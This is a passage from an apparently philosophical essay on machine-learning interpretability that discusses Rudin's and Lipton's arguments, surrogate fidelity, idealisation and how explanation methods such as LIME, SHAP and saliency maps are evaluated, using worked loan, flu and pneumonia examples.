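### How large a readable model can be

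A transparent structure helps only if people can read the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton counts a model as simulatable only if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, though he concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a big enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

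Lipton also notes that a large model may need only a few steps to make each prediction. A full decision tree of depth 20 classifies a case with only 20 comparisons, so a person can check any single prediction, but it has over a million leaves, more than anyone will read. Following one path is enough to establish the faithfulness claim for one patient, while finding an asthma rule before it affects anyone requires reading every path.

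Researchers have no agreed way to decide when a model is too large for a person to simulate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. Earlier researchers compared people's estimates of a linear model's output with its actual output, while the paper's own survey used multiple-choice questions. Experiments on people reading models could show where the limit lies, but some models are plainly beyond it. For example, a linear model with 500 weights takes about 42 minutes to work through at five seconds per term.

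Caruana and colleagues' second model is much bigger. It uses 3,956 features and 4,456 terms to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. At the same speed, a person would need more than six hours to work through a single prediction. The paper therefore shows only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For one patient, whose predicted probability of readmission is 0.9264, all six terms are drugs, most of them for treating cancer or its side effects. Their contributions add up to 1.54.

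The six terms on display leave out most of what raised this patient's score. A probability of 0.9264 corresponds to log odds of about 2.53, and the average readmission rate of 8.91 percent to about −2.32. All the terms together therefore raised the score by roughly 4.9 above that baseline. The six on display account for less than a third of that increase, and the other 4,450 account for the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not give a complete explanation. They add that the number of terms relevant to any one patient is often below 100, which is still a lot to keep in mind at once.

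In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, a report of a 2022 panel, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compares explanations of black boxes to snapshots that show flat ground although the whole structure is a mountain. The six terms are also a snapshot, though of a model with nothing hidden. Each value is exact because the model added it to the score. However, a sorting program selected the terms, and the user may wonder whether it selected well. She can settle that by having someone recompute the sum and list the terms left out, which nobody could do for a black box. So the question does arise for a model of this size, but it can be answered quickly.

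### Weights that change sign

A reader can draw false conclusions about the world even from a model with one or two weights. Lipton mentions that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. Here is a small invented population in which this happens.

| Group | People | Flu cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, unvaccinated | 400 | 40 | 10% |
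| Young, vaccinated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Old, vaccinated | 400 | 100 | 25% |

Vaccination goes with a rate 5 points lower in both age groups. But most vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often. Overall, 105 of the 500 vaccinated people fall ill (21 percent) and 70 of the 500 unvaccinated (14 percent). Let $V$ be 1 for a vaccinated person and $A$ be 1 for an old one, and 0 otherwise. A least-squares fit on vaccination alone gives

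$$\text{risk} = 0.14 + 0.07\,V,$$

and a fit on both features gives

$$\text{risk} = 0.10 - 0.05\,V + 0.20\,A.$$

Adding a column for age changed the weight on vaccination from +0.07 to −0.05. Both models are fully readable, and each weight accurately describes its own model's arithmetic. The first model does add 7 percentage points to a person's risk if they are vaccinated. A reader who concludes that vaccines cause flu has drawn a false conclusion from a correct understanding of the model, and she can't tell from either number in the first formula that age is missing.

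LIME's weights can also change sign when the user picks a different kernel width, even though the black box stays the same. Two opposite accounts of how a feature counted in the same model cannot both be right. In the flu example, the stated reason changed along with the model itself, so the instability weakens the claim that the reason is a good one, but not the claim that it is faithful to the model.

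Caruana and colleagues also warn that their curves would change if they added or removed correlated features and retrained. Their pneumonia model has a small jump in risk at age 67, and they suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain it. But the graph would look the same if the jump came from overfitting or from correlation with another variable, which they say is also possible.

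### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Two models can also fit the same data equally well while using different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

The bank's 1,000 applicants can illustrate this with a different assumption about who repays. Suppose that all 450 high earners in postcode A would repay and none of the 450 low earners in postcode B would. Of the 50 low earners in A, 25 would repay, and so would 25 of the 50 high earners in B. The rules "approve postcode A" and "approve high earners" would then each decide 950 cases correctly. No rule using only postcode and income could do better, because half of the applicants in each of the two groups of 50 would repay.

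An algorithm like CORELS has no way to choose between them. As Rudin describes it, CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

$$\text{share misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules},$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of error it will accept to save one rule. Both rules score $0.05 + \lambda$. The winner may depend on something as trivial as the order of the columns in the file. A low earner in postcode B gets a refusal either way, and the bank will tell her, truthfully, that the reason was her postcode or that it was her income. For the 50 high earners in B the decision itself depends on the tie.

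A defender of premise 4 can correctly reply that whichever rule the bank deploys, the reason it gives is the one the rule used. Because the stated reason is the one the model computed with, the applicant is justified in believing that the model refused her because of her postcode. But this doesn't justify her in believing that the repayment data singled out postcode as what matters, since the data favoured income just as much.

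The tie may even help the bank. If its staff think it wrong to refuse people because of where they live, they can switch to the income rule without losing accuracy. They can make this normative choice because they can see both rules. Two black boxes could differ in the same way without anybody noticing.

The Rashomon effect also bears on the pneumonia team's assumption that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks had found it too. A network that predicts accurately must give the asthmatic patients in the data a low risk on the whole. But it could do so using other features that go together with asthma, and then correcting its response to the asthma column would do little to fix the problem. The readable model gave the team good grounds to suspect the networks, but it could not show which features the networks relied on.

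### Trust in data, labels and code

A sceptic who has asked whether the court's software really runs the three rules can also ask the judge whether the clerk entered the right number of prior offences. The model predicts arrests, so if the judge cares about crimes, she also needs some reason to think that arrests track them. Each answer will cite something else, such as a test of the software, a police database or a study of arrest patterns, and the sceptic can ask about that too. This chain looks just like the one from the neighbour's report of the snake back to the curator of the reptile house.

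So premise 4 is false if it means that an interpretable model's reasons need no further justification for any purpose. It is true of the faithfulness claim for a short model, where the judge can check the software by working out a few cases by hand. A defender of the regress argument can then claim only that relying on an explained black box requires more justification than relying on an interpretable model. The black box's user also depends on data, labels and code, so she has every burden the judge has, and she must check Rudin's second model as well.

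This reply seems right, though the shared burdens aren't always equal. Rudin points out that COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and that if 1 percent of entries had typing errors, more than half of all surveys would contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73 percent. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so on the same assumption about 3 percent of cases would contain a mistake. Readable models can also expose faults in the data. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the dataset recorded no heart rates between 40 and 120. Somebody had apparently coded all of those patients as 0, meaning "normal".

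In another respect, an interpretable model may need more justification than a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* observes that builders have to put a good deal of subject expertise into an interpretable model to match a black box's accuracy. For the logistic regression in the pneumonia project, medical experts divided age into ten ranges, such as 18 to 39 and 84 to 88. When Caruana and colleagues trained their own model on features divided this way by experts, its AUC fell by about 0.01. A sceptic can ask why the experts chose those ranges, but this question doesn't arise for a model that uses age in years.

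The additional burden of justifying an explanation method also falls only on people who use the black box's explanation. A hospital that relies only on a record of correct predictions has no such method to justify. But that record would have looked excellent for the asthma rule, and without some account of what the model uses, the staff would have had to guess where to look for the problem.

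## Whether a faithful explanation makes the black box redundant

Suppose the bank does the extra work of justifying its explanation method, so that its staff are fully justified in believing an explanation of the loan model $f$. If the explanation is a readable model that gives the same output as $f$ in every case, they could delete $f$ and use the explanation to decide who gets a loan. Trusting a justified explanation would then amount to trusting an interpretable model, and a defender of the regress argument could reach its conclusion without an endless series of justifications.

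### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box, so nobody would need the black box any more. An explanation that is less than completely faithful is wrong about the black box for some inputs. Since people go on using black boxes alongside their explanations, she concludes that the explanations must be wrong.

A perfect copy makes the black box redundant only if people can read the copy and it matches the black box on every possible input. A second neural network that matched the first exactly could replace it without explaining anything. To see why the match must cover every possible input, suppose all the bank's high earners so far lived in postcode A and all its low earners in postcode B. The income rule $g$ would match $f$ on every applicant so far, but the two would give different results for the first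 high earner to apply from B. If both conditions hold, the bank has no reason to keep using the black box, though it may have needed the black box to find the copy. Rudin herself accepts opaque algorithms as a research tool, for example to learn how much accuracy is attainable.

Afroogh and colleagues restate the dilemma as one of two paradoxes. The other, the deep-superficial paradox, is that an account faithful to a complex model is too detailed for most users to follow, and simplifying it enough for them to follow makes it incomplete or false. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a user study on identifying fake reviews, reports a similar tension. Explanations that reflect a model's internals may strike users as opaque or arbitrary. Users find explanations more useful when they resemble the way people usually explain things, but such explanations may have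 little to do with what the model did.

The proxy model paradox is closer to Rudin's dilemma. Afroogh and colleagues call the black box $M_1$ and its proxy, or surrogate, $M_2$, and define the set

$$P = \{M_2 \mid M_2 \text{ does not completely and faithfully match } M_1\}.$$

A complete proxy represents $M_1$'s computation in sufficient detail, and a faithful one represents it accurately. If the proxy, $M_2$, is outside $P$, both models are interpretable and the proxy is unnecessary, an outcome called self-elimination. If $M_2$ is in $P$, its relation to $M_1$ remains opaque, so a third model, $M_3$, is needed to explain that relation. Either $M_3$ explains everything, which again makes the arrangement unnecessary, or it is also in $P$ and requires $M_4$, and so on without end.

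They compare this to Russell's paradox, the contradiction that follows from supposing there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. But an explanation that leaves people with no further need of explanation has succeeded, and no contradiction follows from that.

The regress does not follow either, because their definition of $P$ judges $M_3$ by the wrong standard. $M_3$ was meant to explain how $M_2$ relates to $M_1$, yet it counts as a failure unless it matches $M_1$ completely. A tester who changes only an applicant's income learns something important about how $g$ relates to $f$, even though her finding is far from a complete match with $f$. $P$ also groups incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, so an entirely true explanation of a small part of $f$ belongs to $P$ along with an entirely false one.

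### What a 90 percent agreement rate leaves open

Most surrogates in use are imperfect copies. The loan surrogate $g$ agrees with $f$ on 900 of the bank's 1,000 applicants. Suppose repayment records show that $f$ is right in 880 cases, 800 of the 900 where the models agree and 80 of the 100 where they disagree. Only two outputs are possible, so exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree.

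| Applicants | Number | $f$ right | $g$ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ and $g$ agree | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| $f$ and $g$ disagree | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 820 |

If the bank replaced $f$ with $g$, it would make 60 more mistakes. In general, if the models disagree on a share $d$ of cases and $f$ is right on a share $r$ of those,

$$\text{accuracy of } g = \text{accuracy of } f + d\,(1 - 2r).$$

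With $d = 0.1$ and $r = 0.8$, this gives $0.88 - 0.06 = 0.82$. But with 90 percent agreement, $g$'s accuracy could be as low as 78 percent, if $f$ were right in all the disputed cases, or as high as 98 percent, if $f$ were right in none. Agreement can be lower in practice. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85 percent and LIME often scored lower. At 85 percent, a surrogate for $f$ could have any accuracy from 73 to 97 percent.

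The bank can run both models on every applicant and withhold the explanation in the tenth of cases where $g$ and $f$ disagree. This check does not reveal the errors in the 900 cases where they agree, all of which $f$ decided by postcode and $g$ attributes to income. So the agreement rate shows neither that $g$ is accurate enough to replace $f$ nor that $f$ used $g$'s reasons.

### Explanations that copy only part of the model

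Rudin's dilemma assumes that an explanation is a single model meant to match the black box everywhere, but a local surrogate only has to match it near one case. Suppose a black-box lending model sorts applicants into 10,000 groups and scores each group with its own linear formula. In one group, each $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 3 points. A local surrogate that returned the group's formula would be exact for everyone in it. Every applicant could have a faithful explanation in this way, but the bank would still need the black box, because no single formula could be used to decide about applicants from other groups and nobody could read all 10,000 as one model.

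Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a reason to think such cases are rare. They conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. They define "useful" by comparing what a user knows before and after she sees the explanation. Beforehand, she knows the output for her own case, $f(x_0)$, so she can rule out every model that would have given a different output. The explanation also lets her rule out models that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the models that remain form a less complex set than the output alone left her with. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

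Many popular explanations fail this test. The slope of $f$ at one point is uninformative if the user knows only that $f$ is differentiable, because a function with that slope can take almost any value a small step away. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative under the same assumption. SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the features, is uninformative about a decision tree unless the user knows that the tree is shallow.

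The 10,000 formulas avoid this problem only if the applicant also learns which group hers covers. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the formula would still hold once she had paid off $5,000. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes can become informative when someone attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case. The applicant then needs a reason to believe the attestation, which the formula can't give her. Even if their conjecture is right, it does not rescue Rudin's dilemma, because "simple" for them can mean that a function's output never changes steeply, and people may be unable to read such a function.

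A true statement about part of the black box need not copy it. Suppose an engineer proves from the code that $f$ never uses income. With two postcodes and two income levels, 16 decision rules are possible. A low earner from postcode B who knows only that the model refused her can rule out 8 of them. Once she learns that the model ignores income, only 2 remain, "refuse everyone" and "approve only postcode A". She can't tell which one $f$ follows, so she couldn't use the proof to replace $f$, but she knows that a pay rise would not have helped.

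For example, a judge who knows from Rudin's account that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime can avoid assuming that the score already reflects a particularly violent offence. She doesn't need a copy of COMPAS to do this.

Partial statements can also be useless, as Rudin shows with saliency maps of a photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which pixels mattered, but they don't show what the network did with them. So an explanation can avoid Rudin's dilemma and still not help anybody. The proof about income helped the applicant because she wanted to know what it proved.

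### Rationalisation and idealisation

Some critics think post hoc explanations are much like the rationalisations people give when they defend a decision with reasons other than the ones that led to it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* reports that these critics call the explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding people get from them "ersatz". *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that post hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output, so nobody can use one to contest a decision. This overstates the case, since the post hoc method LIME fits its weights to the black box's own outputs.

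A more careful version of the objection starts from the premises that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives a different output. The critic infers that the surrogate probably gives people no significant understanding of the black box. In a 2022 reply, the philosopher Will Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because scientists get understanding from models with the same two defects.

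His main example is the ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

which relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of $n$ moles of gas through a constant $R$. Physicists derive it by assuming that gas particles never interact. Particles do interact, and at high pressure the law's predictions go wrong. It still helps people understand why a balloon swells as it rises into thinner air. Philosophers of science call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation.

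Fleisher argues that LIME idealises black boxes in three of the ways scientists idealise the world. Its short linear formulas are simple enough to understand. Setting most of their weights to zero shows which features make no important difference. And LIME considers only small changes to a case, so its explanations focus on changes a person might actually make. Learning that slightly more income would have been enough is more useful to a loan applicant than a full account of the network.

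If Fleisher is right, an idealised explanation can give a user understanding even though parts of it are false. Premise 1 of the regress argument would then be too strong, because it requires her to be justified in believing that the explanation is faithful.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so accepting one is analogous to accepting a post hoc explanation as a simplification of a black box. In both cases, it recommends that users keep track of where the simplification departs from the truth. The analogy is partly fair, but people who use an explained black box have to accept two simplifications. The black box simplifies the facts about who repays, and the explanation simplifies the black box. With a short rule list, the bank only has to accept a simplification of the facts.

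### Telling a useful idealisation from a deceptive one

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, but notes that some idealisations fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as travelling much further. It therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

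To separate the two kinds of case, Sullivan borrows a rule from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A model may distort only features that make no difference to what it explains. Physicists can check that the ideal gas law obeys this rule by putting the interactions back in. In terms of the volume per mole, $V_m$, a more accurate law is

$$\frac{PV_m}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V_m} + \frac{C}{V_m^2} + \dots,$$

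where the coefficients $B$, $C$ and so on represent the effects of interactions and depend on temperature. When the gas is thin, $V_m$ is large, the extra terms almost vanish, and the ideal gas law is left. At high pressure they no longer vanish, and physicists use a different law.

This rule sorts the loan explanations correctly. LIME's formula gives income a weight of zero, and $f$ does ignore income. The surrogate $g$ leaves out postcode, the only feature that affects $f$, so it fails as an idealisation of $f$ despite its 90 percent agreement rate. Sullivan applies the same approach to leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations, and finds that they commonly fail as idealisations too.

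Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a blog post that defends simplified explanations, offers the more practical criterion that an omission is harmful when it changes which intervention people would choose. Someone who uses the ideal gas law where attraction between molecules matters might wrongly conclude that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion. Similarly, a refused applicant from postcode B who relied on $g$ would have reason to look for a better-paid job, but only moving house would change $f$'s decision.

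To apply either criterion, a user must already know something about the black box. The loan officer can't tell whether it is safe to leave out postcode unless she knows whether postcode makes a difference, which is part of what she wanted to learn from the explanation. Physicists could check the gas law against a more detailed theory of gases, but the loan officer has only the explanation on her screen.

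She also can't rely on how convincing the explanation feels. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people are vulnerable to explanations that follow the field's best practice, because people tend to overtrust systems that seem transparent. The researchers demonstrated this problem in a user study.

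The person who supplies the explanation may also want to mislead. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can result from a method's limits. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt and Raidl, 2022) argues that most situations in which people ask for explanations are adversarial. Post hoc explanations are ambiguous enough that a provider can choose one that suits her interests. A bank that wants to hide that it judges applicants by their postcode could show them $g$ and truthfully advertise $g$'s 90 percent agreement rate.

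So the appeal to idealisation brings back the demand for justification in a weaker form. The user has to be justified in believing that whatever the explanation distorts makes no difference to her question, rather than that it is faithful in every detail. Fleisher answers that people should judge surrogates as scientists judge their models, by how well they predict and explain. That is reasonable, but 90 percent agreement is already quite good prediction, and it was not enough to rule out $g$.

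### Zerilli's defence of incomplete explanations

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, also treats prediction as central. He argues that a short, idealised explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that decided the vote, such as a belief that the ban will protect local recreational facilities. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks machines that take over human decisions should generally meet the same standard.

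Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He doesn't claim that models literally have either. But it can be useful to describe an image classifier as believing that snow indicates a wolf, which is roughly what LIME revealed about a network trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Anyone who learns this can reject the classification without an account of the network's weights, because snow is not a property of wolves.

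The comparison with human decisions sets a fairly low standard. Afroogh and colleagues mention people who say they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when their choice actually depended on which hand they favour. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, but he sees no reason to think that explanations of models are less faithful.

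He also argues, independently of the comparison, that an explanation should be brief enough for people to grasp and should let them predict the model's outputs much better than chance, including for new inputs. He requires prediction because an explanation of a past decision should cite factors from which an observer could have predicted it. He still wants deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, when the short explanation predicts badly, or when the model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of.

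The loan surrogate $g$ is brief, and it predicts $f$'s decisions for 90 percent of the bank's applicants. Someone who used it to assess the refusals in postcode B would probably find them justified, since low income is an ordinary ground for refusing a loan, but she would be assessing a reason $f$ never used. Zerilli considers a similar case, Rudin's example of an explanation that cites race when the model used age and criminal history. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts accurately, because it picks up a real correlation between race and the features the model used. A campaigner might well want to know about that correlation, but a defendant challenging his own score needs to know that the model used his age and criminal history, so that he can check whether the court entered them correctly.

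Zerilli's requirement would exclude $g$ if the predictions had to cover unusual applicants as well as typical ones, because $g$ does no better than chance when the four combinations of postcode and income count equally.

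## How explanation methods are tested when the model's reasons are unknown

Readers can see that the loan surrogate $g$ gives the wrong reasons, because the hidden model $f$ is small enough to write out in a table. Nobody has such a table for a deep network, so testers need another way to tell whether an explanation is right. Most of their tests are for attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, which score each input feature's contribution to an output. If premise 3 is correct, each of these tests must also be justified.

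### The missing ground truth

A tester can measure how often a model is wrong by comparing its predictions with what actually happened, but to measure how often an explanation is wrong, she would need a record of the model's actual reasons, which researchers call the ground truth. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that this record generally does not exist for neural networks. Nobody can verify the explanation, so nobody can verify a quality score calculated from it either. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

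Developers have sometimes judged explanations by eye instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a network's output back through its layers to map which pixels contributed to it. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the original paper on the method relied mostly on experiments showing the visual quality of these maps. But a map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if the network relied on the branch to classify the image.

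Anyone who can run $f$ can find out whether a higher income would have changed a decision. It is much harder to say how much income contributed, even for a simple model, because the answer depends on what the applicant is compared with. Suppose a model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. Her income contributed 80 points compared with earning nothing, 0 points compared with earning 40 thousand, and −40 points compared with earning 60 thousand. All three answers are correct, so a tester has to choose a comparison, usually called a baseline, before the question has a single answer.

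### Deleting features

The most direct test is to delete the features that an explanation names and see how much the output changes. Let $S$ be the set of features named. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } S).$$

If the model relied on $S$, deleting $S$ should lower the output a lot, so a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness. Keeping only $S$ should lower the output very little, so the explanation's sufficiency score should be low. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where measures of faithfulness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This happens with the following invented lending model.

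| Information the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Income, guarantor and savings | 1.0 |
| Guarantor and savings | 0.6 |
| Income and savings | 0.9 |
| Income only | 0.2 |
| Guarantor only | 0.6 |

One explanation attributes an applicant's score to her income, and another attributes it to her guarantor. Deleting income lowers the score by 0.4, while deleting the guarantor lowers it by only 0.1, so income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But keeping only income leaves the score 0.8 below the original, while keeping only the guarantor leaves it 0.4 below, so the guarantor is the better explanation by sufficiency. Both calculations are correct. Comprehensiveness should matter to the applicant if she might lose her job, and sufficiency should matter if she has to apply with only one thing in her favour.

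Two other deletion tests are popular for images. Pixel-Flipping removes pixels in order of their scores and tracks how fast the model's output falls. Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of pixels and tests whether removing groups with higher total scores causes larger falls.

All these tests assume that deleting a feature removes its information and does nothing else. But every pixel in an image needs a value, so the tester has to replace the deleted pixels with black, grey or a random colour. The altered image may be unlike any in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Hedström and colleagues cite several studies in which the ranking of explanation methods changed when testers masked the pixels differently.

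A variant called Remove and Retrain avoids the strange pictures by training a new model on data without the deleted features. Krishna, Han and colleagues object in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people often use post hoc explanations without access to the underlying model, so they can't retrain it. Retraining can also give the wrong answer. If a tester removed postcode from the bank's records and trained a new model to imitate $f$'s decisions, the new model would use income instead and still match 90 percent of them. She might conclude that postcode hardly mattered, although $f$ used only postcode.

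### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran a more basic test of whether a saliency map depends at all on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. For Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, this took 17 steps. After each step they drew the map again and compared it with the original. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that showed what it had learned should have looked quite different.

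Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network but discards negative influences, did not change no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did change. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several steps, but the correlation between the old and new scores, with their plus and minus signs included, fell to zero almost immediately.

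In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95 percent accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake some of the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

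They compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using a model. The pictures looked strikingly similar. To explain this, they analysed a network with a single small filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of even colour and different at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the filter is random.

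A method that fails this test is useless for finding out what a network has learned, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method works. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would produce new speckle. Developers sometimes infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a new image model, reports that the model's maps changed when its weights were random, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

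Whether a method fails the randomisation test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and a random one might both produce maps of its outline, and the test could then fail a method that works. The test therefore rests on an assumption about the images, and somebody has to check that assumption with another experiment, which is broadly in line with premise 3.

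### Planting a known reason

Testers can also build a model whose reasons they know. Ribeiro and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested LIME on classifiers limited to ten features. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a collection of such models with matching datasets. Each model has a known formula, so its designers can derive the correct score for every feature and compare it with the score a method gives.

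They derive the correct scores relative to a baseline, since most attribution methods use one. The applicant with an income of 40 thousand shows that a method using another baseline could describe the model correctly and still get a bad mark. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines true importance by changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the output, and notes that many attribution methods estimate importance in the same way. A good mark then means that a method accurately calculates what it was designed to calculate, but not necessarily what the user wanted to know.

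Planting a reason in the data is less reliable than planting it in the model. If a tester stamps a watermark on every horse photograph, as in the farm-animal example, the network may still learn to recognize the horse instead, and the tester may mark a faithful explanation as wrong. Hedström and colleagues warn about this and conclude that only perfect knowledge of the model gives true ground truth. The tester can at least check for this problem by removing the watermark from some photographs and running the network on them again, which requires no explanation method.

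*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial tabular data and found that none was best under all conditions. It recommends that software that builds models automatically should show users which attribution method it uses and how accurate that method has proved. It also warns that methods chosen by reputation may produce plausible but inaccurate explanations.

A tester who relies on the benchmark also has to assume that a method that recovers the reasons of planted models, which are small and artificial, will recover those of a large network trained on messy data. The planted models are not black boxes to whoever writes the answer key, because that person knows their formulas. Scientists often infer from known cases to new ones, but they support the inference by checking some of the new cases, and here nobody has the answers needed to check them.

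### When methods disagree about the same output

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The interviewees mostly looked at the top five to ten features, so the researchers based several measures of agreement on these. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common,

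$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. If one method ranks its top three features, in order, as age, prior offences and sex, and another ranks them as prior offences, age and race, the feature agreement is 2/3 but the rank agreement is 0.

They then applied six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants, labelled by COMPAS risk. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more about text. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. For images,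 LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches, agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

These figures don't show how many of the explanations were wrong. LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares of credit measure different things, so two different lists can both be correct. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces disagreements to choices hidden in the methods, such as the baseline and the rule for what counts as an absent feature. Mattioli and colleagues argue that methods with different assumptions about what an explanation is may not be comparable at all.

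That defence of the methods doesn't help the loan officer much. She sees one list headed by income and another headed by postcode, and neither is labelled with the question it answers. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed machine learning practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Agreement between methods would not settle whether to rely on the explanations either, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

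When two features are strongly correlated, some disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts the four-line core proof. In the bank example, the postcode and income rules are equally accurate. A faithful ranking must put postcode first for one rule and income first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one must rank the pair.

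Someone who wants to know how the deployed model works can give up stability, because a faithful explanation should change when the model does. The theorem also applies to readable rule lists, so it gives interpretable models no advantage.

### What an attribution can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result that applies to one model at a time. It covers methods with two properties that their developers usually advertise as strengths, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The first property, also called completeness but with a different meaning, is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline cases $X$:

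$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The second, linearity, is that if a model just adds up functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The problem arises even in a model with a single feature. Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone, and both give an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars a score of 50. Near that income, each extra thousand dollars adds a point at the first bank and subtracts one at the second. If the average score at both banks is 40, completeness requires both explanations to give income a score of $50 - 40 = +10$. The explanations are therefore identical, and the applicant can't learn from them whether earning more would raise or lower her score.

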